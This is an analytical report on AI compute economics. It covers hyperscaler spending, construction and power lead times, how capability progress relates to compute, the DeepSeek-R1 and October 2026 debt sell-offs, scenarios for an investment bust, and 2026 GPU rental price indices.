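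The companies now have much less spare cash. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning their operations brought in less cash than they spent on new assets. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the preceding twelve months was $62 billion, down 70 per cent from a year earlier. Companies with plenty of spare cash can keep building when investors lose confidence, so a loss of confidence now would probably cut these companies' spending more than an equal one would have in 2024.

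### Why larger budgets take longer to work

A developer with a few million dollars can have extra compute within days. A developer with a hundred billion cannot, because nobody has that much spare capacity to sell. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how lead times grow with the size of the investment:

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
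| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Larger orders for AI chips take longer to fill because they exhaust the spare capacity that makes smaller orders quick. Cloud providers keep some chips free, and Google Cloud takes reservations a few days ahead or less. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips needs more than these spare chips and has to order new ones, which takes tens of weeks. Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips when it expanded one of its research clusters. A buyer of hundreds of thousands of chips runs out of buildings to put them in. If several buyers want millions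 each, the chip factories run out of capacity. More machines for an existing factory take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and raise the share of chips that work. Building a new factory adds years for permits and construction.

The estimates for the largest data centres are rough. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, expected its 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, to take two years from the start of construction, whereas Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five. Epoch AI chose a figure near the low end because companies can use a site's first buildings while the others go up. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a determined company can sometimes build much faster than the table's estimates.

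Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that lead times lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, though it considers an increase of only four months plausible. It argued that investors will not fund a thousandfold expansion at once, but will fund a tenfold one and wait for the returns before deciding on the next. Longer lead times make each wait longer. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in a year, from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lead times to delay it to about 2035.

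The hyperscalers' spending grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, and they have made commitments years ahead, before they could know the returns. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, some of which extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, citing the company's filing). Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029. Physical delays have still reduced some planned spending. Microsoft had the money, but in October it cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

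A company that cannot wait for new data centres can rent computing capacity from one that built earlier. Alphabet uses capacity from other firms, including SpaceX, to serve large cloud customers. Its finance chief expects this to reduce profit margins for a while, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Renting cuts Alphabet's own wait for capacity towards zero, but it doesn't add to the world's stock of chips.

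### Power and permits

Electricity also takes time to secure, and for the largest sites it can take longer than anything else. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Some projects also need a federal environmental review before construction, and these reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expects reviews to matter less in the current political climate. A data centre that draws power from the grid also needs the utility's approval to connect, and the utility may have to build new lines or substations first.

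Building a data centre costs about $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt of power capacity, according to S&P Global (2026). At that price, the four companies' entire 2026 budgets would pay for roughly 24 to 29 gigawatts. The actual figure is lower because the budgets also cover other things. But all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so adding even half of the 24 to 29 gigawatts would more than double the total.

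When a company works on chips, building and power at the same time, the slowest of them sets the lead time:

$$L = \max(L_{\text{chips}},\ L_{\text{building}},\ L_{\text{power}})$$

If chips take six months, the building 18 months and the grid connection three years, the site opens in three years, and paying extra for faster chip delivery doesn't open it sooner. If the company applies for the connection only after it has raised the money, the approval time adds to those three years. Developers can shorten the wait by seeking permits before they have funding, or by reopening an old power plant, as the owners of Three Mile Island are doing.

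Because of these delays, a cut in spending can take effect faster than an equal rise. A company with finished, powered buildings that halves its chip orders will have fewer chips than planned within about six months. If it doubles its orders instead, it may have nowhere to plug in the extra chips for two or three years. Long contracts slow cuts, however. A company in Alphabet's position may have to pay for much of what it has ordered even if it no longer wants it, and how much Alphabet could cancel is not public.

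### Progress sped up once and then held steady

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's time horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

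Epoch AI finds that frontier AI capability scores have risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. By its figures, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, a rise of about 15 points a year. Over the same period, annual growth in capital spending rose from 56 per cent to 87 per cent.

The evidence that AI progress has accelerated looks fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to past results and compared how well each predicted results not used to fit it. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023, and two separate straight lines gave the best predictions.

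The date and size of the acceleration are less certain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its detection method looks for one sudden break, while a real acceleration may be gradual. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ scores. If ten points represent a larger gain in capability at the top of the scale than lower down, a steady rise of 14 points a year could hide a continuing acceleration, and if they represent a smaller gain, it could hide a slowdown.

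Taking the scale at face value, steady progress is what one would expect if capability depends on the logarithm of compute. Write $E$ for the ECI score and $C$ for compute:

$$E = a + b \log C$$

If compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, the score rises by $b \log g$ a year. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which takes far more additional compute each time. Doubling the annual gain requires squaring the growth factor. If compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have to grow 6.25-fold a year to double its contribution to progress.

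The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that rate has not risen even though spending growth has sped up. Part of the difference may come from higher chip and memory prices, and from spending on buildings and power connections for chips that will come later. On this reading, the extra money hasn't yet raised the growth rate of compute, so there is no missing response to explain.

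The logarithm does not explain why progress sped up in 2024. The computing power of new chips grew fastest in 2023, and its growth then fell by more than half while progress sped up. Chips bought in 2023 could have given a temporary lift to models released in 2024, but they do not explain well why the faster pace has lasted until late 2026. Reasoning models fit the timing better, although the first appeared five months after the estimated break.

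Lead times suggest that much of the effect is still to come. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres the other 35 per cent. The servers may be running within months, but a new building may take a year or two, and a developer then has to train and test a model on the chips inside it. Very little of the money spent in 2026 can have affected GPT-6 Astra. If delay is the explanation, progress should speed up in 2027 and 2028, provided that compute growth speeds up first. One early sign of faster compute growth is that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

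Much of the new compute also went to uses other than improving frontier models. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were only about a ninth of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total. Companies also use compute for cloud customers, advertising, search and their own AI products. Meta has said that Muse, its AI app, takes a great deal of compute to run. On Alphabet's July 2026 results call, however, managers said that compute went to frontier models before search, YouTube and cloud customers, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

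OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and its R&D spending rose substantially. It therefore had much more compute for research, yet it progressed at about the same rate as the rest of the frontier. This means that the steady pace of progress can't be mainly due to delays in bringing compute online or to compute being used to serve customers. The simplest explanation is that capability grows with the logarithm of compute. OpenAI's compute can't keep growing this fast, because once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Capital spending is already near a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

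### Why the largest training run can miss a shock

The boom in compute is barely visible in the amount used to train OpenAI's flagship models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, only three times as many, although it calls the second figure speculative. GPT-5 was released 29 months after GPT-4, and at the usual fivefold growth a year it would have used almost 50 times as much compute. It nevertheless scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

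GPT-5 probably even took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's total compute quadrupled that year. OpenAI spent the money elsewhere in R&D, mostly on experiments and models it did not release. Developers have also shifted effort towards post-training, the techniques they apply after a model's initial training, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from these. xAI apparently chose scale instead. Its Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, took an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, but scored almost three points lower. That estimate is speculative too, but the difference in compute is so large that it would probably remain even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

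Reallocating compute between uses can hide slower growth in the total as well as faster growth. If a developer's R&D compute doubles each year and its final training runs start at a tenth of the total, it has to raise their share to 25 per cent after one year and about 63 per cent after two to keep the runs growing fivefold a year. In the third year the runs would need more compute than it has. This fits Epoch AI's judgement that leading developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after total compute slowed. During that time the largest training runs would keep growing at the same rate while the share of compute left for experiments shrank.

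### Separating money from methods

The acceleration of 2024 had at least two possible causes, more compute and reasoning training, which are hard to separate because investment also paid for much of the work on training methods. If a laboratory spends new funding on experiments that produce a better training method, a model trained with that method can reach a given level of capability with less compute. The gain will look like the result of a clever idea because the model's training compute does not include the experiments.

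In Epoch AI's data, the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by only 6 points a year since September 2024, so compute did not speed up progress where the new method was missing. This suggests that the method explains the faster progress. But the comparison may exaggerate the method's importance, because laboratories put their best researchers and most of their new compute into reasoning models, and other models would have improved faster with the same resources.

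Reasoning training may also have given a temporary boost that now takes more spending to sustain. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Popst suggests that laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. A laboratory can easily increase spending on a method tenfold when it takes 1 per cent of the budget, but not when it takes half. If he is right, progress should slow once reasoning training takes a large share of compute, and then depend more heavily on spending. The ECI showed no such slowdown up to September 2026.

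AI systems that help with research complicate any comparison with later years. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Popst points out that the 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so they don't explain it. Such help could explain the next acceleration, but an observer who looked only at budgets would attribute it to spending.

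The most direct evidence would be figures for the training and R&D compute used for each model. Researchers could then compare models that used similar methods but different amounts of compute, or similar amounts of compute but different methods. But developers of closed models rarely publish these figures, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that they are especially scarce for recent models. Laboratories run such comparisons privately when they decide how to train their next model.

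Timing can also help separate the effect of spending from the effect of new methods. New methods spread between laboratories within months, so their effect should appear almost everywhere at about the same time. Spending should have an effect only after the lead times, and mainly at the companies that spent the money. Budgets alone are weak evidence of that effect, because companies raise them when their models are already improving and customers are buying.

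Delays that a company did not choose would be more informative. When a supplier delivers a data centre six months late or a utility postpones a power connection, the company loses compute for reasons unrelated to how promising its research is. Microsoft's late capacity in 2026 is an example, though $5 billion out of $175 billion is probably too little to affect a model noticeably. A researcher who knew which models each delayed site was meant to train could compare them with models whose chips arrived on time.

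## Two market sell-offs: DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and AI infrastructure debt in autumn 2026

Companies can keep expanding their data centres only while investors or customers supply the money. Investors have sold AI shares heavily twice since the start of 2025: in January 2025 in response to a cheap reasoning model from DeepSeek, and in October 2026 over doubts about whether cloud companies could repay their debts. Neither sell-off took money directly from companies, because most trading is in existing shares and bonds, which investors buy from one another. A sell-off reduces compute only if companies then raise less new money, pay more for it or decide to build less.

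### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much.

A reported training cost of $5.6 million alarmed investors. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, and covered 2.8 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that the extra training to turn V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

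The $5.6 million figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters to process each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, most of the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for R1. Finishing in the reported hours required the chips to run at about a third of their peak speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

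But $5.6 million was the cost of one training run, and the V3 report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still compared it with the entire budgets of American laboratories. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

The difference between o1's and R1's prices was also a poor guide to the difference in their costs, because o1's price included an unknown profit margin. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, only twice R1's price.

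On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Shares in Vistra, an electricity producer that hoped to supply data centres, fell 28 per cent. Investors apparently reasoned that the world would buy fewer chips if a good model needed only a few.

### When efficiency raises demand

The opposite argument dates to 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked this "Jevons paradox" as the market reacted to R1.

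Whether the argument holds depends on the price elasticity of demand, written $\varepsilon$ and counted here as a positive number: the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price. If that elasticity is constant, use $Q$ and total spending $S$ depend on the price $P$ as follows, where $k$ is a constant:

$$Q = kP^{-\varepsilon}, \qquad S = PQ = kP^{1-\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is greater than one, a lower price raises total spending. When it is less than one, a lower price reduces it. For a price that halves:

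| Change in use | Elasticity | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| triples | 1.58 | +50% |
| doubles | 1 | none |
| grows by half | 0.58 | −25% |

Demand for chips follows the same rule if providers pass on the whole saving to customers, but they may not. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for each answer, but providers cut the price by only a quarter and keep the rest as profit. With an elasticity of 1.58, use grows by 58 per cent and customers spend 18 per cent more, but providers need 21 per cent fewer chips. An elasticity above one therefore doesn't by itself prevent a fall in Nvidia's sales.

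The elasticity is also hard to measure for AI because models improve while prices fall. If the price halves in a year and use triples, the elasticity is 1.58 only if the price cut caused all the growth. If better models would have doubled use even at the old price, the price cut raised use by only half, and the elasticity is 0.58. The same data can therefore support either side of the argument about R1, depending on how much of the growth is attributed to better models.

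Training is somewhat different because developers compete to have the best model. A laboratory that learns to train a model with a third of the compute will probably spend the same budget on a better one. A company that only wants to match an existing model has less reason to keep spending as much.

### Spending after the DeepSeek shock

The large companies did not cut their plans. Three days before Nvidia's fall, Meta had announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. On 4 February Alphabet announced a budget of $75 billion, when analysts had expected less than $60 billion. Two days later Amazon said it would spend about $100 billion. All three spent more than planned, and total spending by the hyperscalers rose 73 per cent that year. Nvidia was worth $4 trillion by July, more than before R1.

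Chip purchases rose in 2025, the opposite of what the sell-off implied if it is read as a forecast. The rise is a weak test of the Jevons argument, though, because companies had made many of their commitments before R1 appeared and based their budgets more on expected future demand than on customers' response to lower prices. Spending might even have risen faster without R1. The episode does show that a very large fall in share prices need not reduce compute. Nvidia's biggest customers were paying for chips largely out of their own profits, which the fall in Nvidia's shares did not affect.

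DeepSeek also published its methods, so for other developers R1 was closer to a gain in effective compute than a loss, regardless of how much the chip controls had contributed to those methods.

### The debt sell-off of October 2026

The companies at the centre of the second sell-off, known as neoclouds, depended much more on investors. These newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, typically borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter, four times its operating income.

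Borrowing had become harder before share prices fell. Global issuance of AI debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh, 2026, *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). In mid-October, high American inflation figures made another rise in interest rates more likely, and shares in debt-heavy AI companies fell sharply (CNA, *AI infrastructure firms slump as US rate hike bets rise*). CoreWeave lost more than 15 per cent in a day. An index of semiconductor shares lost 11.6 per cent, or over $1.6 trillion, in six sessions (CNA, *CoreWeave's slump puts spotlight on debt behind AI boom*). By late October, the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had each fallen by well over 30 per cent that month (Formosa Deportiva, *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*). Nebius's shares fell 6 per cent during the rout despite a new credit line from Citi (Moadel,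 2026, *Nebius Declines 6% Despite Fresh Citi Financing*).

The sell-off could affect compute by raising the cost of borrowing to build it. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn at today's price if the borrower repaid in full, so yields rise when prices fall. CoreWeave issued bonds in June at a yield of 9.675 per cent, and by mid-October they yielded about 15 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The company still pays the original rate on those bonds, but it would have to offer close to 15 per cent to sell more.

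The annual price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to about 10 per cent of the insured debt. CNA reported that this implied a nearly 63 per cent chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect.

Investors did not treat all AI companies alike. The German article *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* compared bond yields on 1 December, using a single market-data source:

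| Issuer and year of repayment | Yield |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 2031 | 16.17% |
| Oracle, 2035 | 8.67% |
| Broadcom, 2035 | 6.44% |
| Nvidia, 2031 | 5.61% |
| Amazon, 2031 | 5.47% |

Even CoreWeave could borrow cheaply against chips it was installing under a contract with Meta. In early December it pledged those chips to raise $4.35 billion at three percentage points above a benchmark rate, and investors placed orders for more than $10 billion (UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*). Meanwhile, its ordinary bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16.7 per cent (The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*). Lenders were evidently still willing to finance chips that a rich customer had agreed to rent, but they had become wary of lending to CoreWeave itself.

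A large rise in interest rates causes a proportionally smaller rise in the cost of compute. Suppose a neocloud borrows the full $30,000 price of a chip and repays it in equal instalments over five years. At 7 per cent interest it pays about $7,300 a year, or 84 cents for every hour in the year. At 16 per cent it pays about $9,200, or $1.05 an hour. More than doubling the interest rate therefore raises the hourly cost by a quarter.

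In autumn 2026 neoclouds could have recovered that from new customers, because chips were scarce and rents were rising. CoreWeave said rents for its older chips had risen 30 to 50 per cent in a quarter (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026). Neoclouds could not have done so in a glut, or on chips they had already rented out under multi-year contracts at a fixed price. The effect of a funding shock is therefore state-dependent, and a shock of the same size would have stopped more construction if it had arrived when rents were falling.

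### Whether anyone stopped building

By early December 2026, the largest companies had barely changed their plans. In Fitzgerald's tally, the upper end of the four big companies' combined spending guidance for 2026 fell by only $5 billion between July and October, because of the late deliveries to Microsoft and not because money was short. At the end of October, after all four had reported their third-quarter results, they lost $900 billion of market value in a day, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The companies that had discussed 2027 still planned to increase spending that year.

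CoreWeave did not cut its 2026 budget either. On 10 November, CoreWeave (2026) raised the low end of its capital spending plan from $35 billion to $37 billion and left the high end at $39 billion, because it expected to install equipment sooner than planned. It had doubled its working capacity since January to over 1.7 gigawatts and had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power. Its backlog of contracted revenue had grown from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion.

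The effect on 2027 is less clear. CoreWeave says it will issue no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 unless yields fall, and expects less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind. Its chief executive told analysts that customers' advance payments and partners such as Nvidia should cover most of its 2027 spending. That may work, but CoreWeave can then expand only as fast as customers and suppliers are willing to finance it. Its October bond yields may have reduced its growth in a way that won't be visible in published plans.

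Smaller companies have retreated more visibly. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix abandoned a share listing for its storage subsidiary Solidigm. SB Energy, a SoftBank affiliate, and Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, postponed or suspended theirs, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026). A listing that raises no money is a loss of investment, but none of these companies announced that it had cancelled chip orders as a result.

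A count of stalled data-centre projects would overstate the effect of the sell-off, because projects also stalled for other reasons. The *Financial Times* reported that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, but that count covers months before the sell-off and includes problems with power and permits. Local opposition was already blocking projects in the spring. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on schedule, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. In Asia, banks held up loans for data centres with Chinese tenants in late November because of the new American rule on renting chips (NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*).

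CoreWeave's capital spending is also only about 5 per cent of the four big companies' combined total. If it had stopped buying chips entirely, the loss would have been smaller than the usual gap between estimates of what those four spent in 2025. It would have mattered more to particular customers such as OpenAI, which has contracts worth about $22 billion with CoreWeave.

### How a bust would unfold

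An AI investment bust has not happened yet, so this is a scenario. New fundraising would stop first, as it partly did in October. Companies would then drop projects that existed only as land, permits and plans, since they would lose little. Projects whose builders still needed to borrow would be next. One candidate is a West Virginia data centre planned by Nscale, a British neocloud, under a $45 billion contract with Anthropic. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic might be able to end the contract if Nscale could not raise the money or missed its deadline.

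Chip orders would be harder to cut. Half-finished buildings with a signed tenant would be even harder to cancel, because the owner has already spent much of the money and collects no rent until it hands over the building. Meta has committed to more than $450 billion of leases, which it must pay whether or not it uses the space. Compute would therefore keep growing for months after the crash, and in some places for a couple of years.

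Almost all chips already in data centres would keep running. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and space add to that, but an owner who cannot repay a loan is still better off renting out the chip for 50 cents an hour than turning it off. If the owner fails, the lender takes the chips and has the same incentive to rent them out.

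The likely buyers are companies that still have money, such as Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia has also agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, according to CNA's *Why CoreWeave is in the crosshairs of the AI scare*. Gartner, a research firm, expects 80 per cent of neoclouds to close or lose their independence by 2030, but most of their chips would go to new owners.

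Cheap chips after a bust would help developers that could not previously afford large training runs. This could narrow their lag behind today's leaders, even while the bust slowed progress at the frontier. Some of these developers might be less careful about safety than the leaders.

The telecoms bust after 2000 followed this pattern. American telecoms companies cut capital spending from about $118 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2003, according to the trade association USTelecom. Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million. Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout, on cables that bankrupt companies had laid. An AI bust would leave less spare capacity, because much of the fibre was idle while nearly all AI chips were in use in 2026.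 That capacity would also lose its value sooner, because AI chips age in a few years while fibre stays useful for decades.

We can roughly calculate how long capability would keep rising. Suppose a developer's compute normally quadruples each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. It received three-quarters of its current chips in the past year. The table shows what would happen in the following year if it bought less compute. We assume that it retires no chips, that algorithmic progress continues unchanged and that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with the logarithm of effective compute, gaining 14 points in a normal year.

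| New chips bought | Growth in compute | Growth in effective compute | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 4× | 12× | 14 |
| Same amount as last year | 1.75× | 5.3× | 9 |
| Half of last year's amount | 1.38× | 4.1× | 8 |
| None | 1× | 3× | 6 |

Even with no new chips, the developer makes over 40 per cent of its usual progress. If purchases stopped for two years and then returned to their old growth rate, the developer would end up about 13 months behind its old path. Buying half of last year's amount instead of nothing makes little difference, because even that purchase is tiny compared with the planned one.

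The arithmetic is nearly symmetric. Buying half as many chips as planned would slow progress by 19 per cent, and buying twice as many would speed it up by 23 per cent. If losses and gains differ much in practice, it is because lead times and supply limits affect what money can buy.

These figures are probably too optimistic beyond the first year or two. If better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, algorithmic progress would slow as well, and a developer that cut experiments to protect its final training runs would slow it further.

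### Would the richest companies keep going?

Much of the planned spending depends on lenders, which supports the view of people who expect a bust to delay advanced AI considerably. According to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, the investment bank J.P. Morgan expects the hyperscalers to invest about $5.5 trillion in AI by 2030 and to fund only about a quarter of it from cash flow and share issues. Gartner thinks revenue will be too low for all the planned spending to earn a profit, and that companies may have to write off part of the value of more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure. If lenders came to agree with Gartner, even very large companies would have to slow their spending.

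Those companies are confident that they can raise the money. "We can fund this plan," Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta was considering $95 billion. Lenders also still trust the strongest borrowers. Over three months, the extra interest they demanded on Oracle's debt rose by 1.78 percentage points, while for four large cloud competitors it rose by only 0.15 points. Parekh expects companies to build the data centres anyway, but more slowly and with more careful financing.

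The effect of a funding shortfall depends largely on its cause. If lenders pull back from neoclouds while customers still want more compute than they can get, richer companies have good reason to take over the sites and chips. This describes October 2026 fairly well. If customers stop buying, even the richest companies have less reason to build.

Demand also showed some signs of weakening that autumn. In October CNA reported that revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed but was still fast, and OpenAI disclosed a projected revenue gap of around $20 billion. OpenAI then ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, almost 20 per cent below its target and about the same as in September, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, which cites *The Guardian*. The November shortfall seems to be due in large part to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, so the problem may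 be specific to OpenAI. OpenAI also has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and can pay its suppliers for some time. But it has reduced the size of its latest funding round, and a few more quarters without growth would give its suppliers a stronger reason to cancel chip orders than what happened to CoreWeave's bonds.

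## The compute shortage of 2026 and its effect on prices

For most of 2026, customers wanted more compute than the AI industry could supply, the opposite of the problem OpenAI reported in November. The main cause was the spread of AI agents, which use far more tokens than conversations do. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, shows how quickly demand grew. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April. Outside software that calls OpenAI's models used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March. New chips take too long to arrive for supply to keep up with such growth, so chip rents rose. The prices people pay to use AI models responded much less to the shortage.

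### Chip rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 rental prices since 2023 in two series. The first is the price of a one-year contract, from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The second, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines prices from across the market, giving extra weight to the hyperscalers' clouds. The contract prices below are midpoints of the published ranges, in dollars per chip-hour.

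| Period | One-year contract | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| April to June 2024 | 2.35 | 4.77 |
| October to December 2024 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| April to June 2025 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | – |

In 2023 chips were scarce, and renting one on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. Rents then fell for two years as supply caught up and cloud companies with idle chips competed for customers. Most observers expected the fall to continue, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (such as the B200) do the same work more cheaply. As late as October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported that the software company Cast AI expected prices to fall sharply in the coming quarters. The contract price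 reached its lowest point that month.

By March 2026 the contract price had risen 38 per cent. Most people had expected it to fall, so the shock was larger than the rise itself. If the price had kept falling as it did over the previous year, it would have been about $1.58 in March. The actual price was almost 50 per cent higher.

The composite shows no shortage over those five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains why posted prices can fail to reflect one. Cloud companies that rent chips on demand usually keep their price fixed while the share of chips in use rises and falls. They raise it only once they are confident that their chips will stay fully rented at the higher price. Posted prices therefore stay flat for long periods and then jump, and a company's website can still list a price when it has no chips left to rent.

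Two younger companies, Silicon Data and Ornn, publish rent indices that differ widely. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports that Silicon Data put the B200 at just under $5 an hour in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. Ornn had the same chip at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz. The B200's rent therefore rose by less than a fifth on Silicon Data's index and more than doubled on Ornn's, mostly because Ornn's starting figure was much lower.

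Silicon Data and Ornn collect different prices. Silicon Data combines about 100 sources, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, while Ornn uses prices negotiated between buyers and data centres, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. CF Benchmarks (2026) said it launched another H100 index in July because no single transparent reference price was widely established.

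Press reports from October 2026 of Ornn's figures also conflict, although they all draw on one blog post by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Asianet Newsable reported that since January rents had risen 160 per cent for the H200, 120 for the B200 and 35 for the H100. It added that rents for all the chips a16z tracked were 9 to 143 per cent higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 143 per cent for the H200, 111 for the B200, 54 for the H100 and 9 for the older A100, but described these as rises since 1 January.

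The lower H200 figure and the higher H100 figure may therefore measure how far rents are above the depreciation line. This is consistent with the H100 figures, because the line falls by about 13 per cent over nine and a half months, so a rent that has risen 35 per cent is about 55 per cent above it. It is inconsistent with the H200 figures, because a rent that has risen 160 per cent must be more than 160 per cent above a falling line that started at the same price. Neither reading fits all the numbers, but under both, the H200's rent more than doubled and the H100's rose by at least a third.

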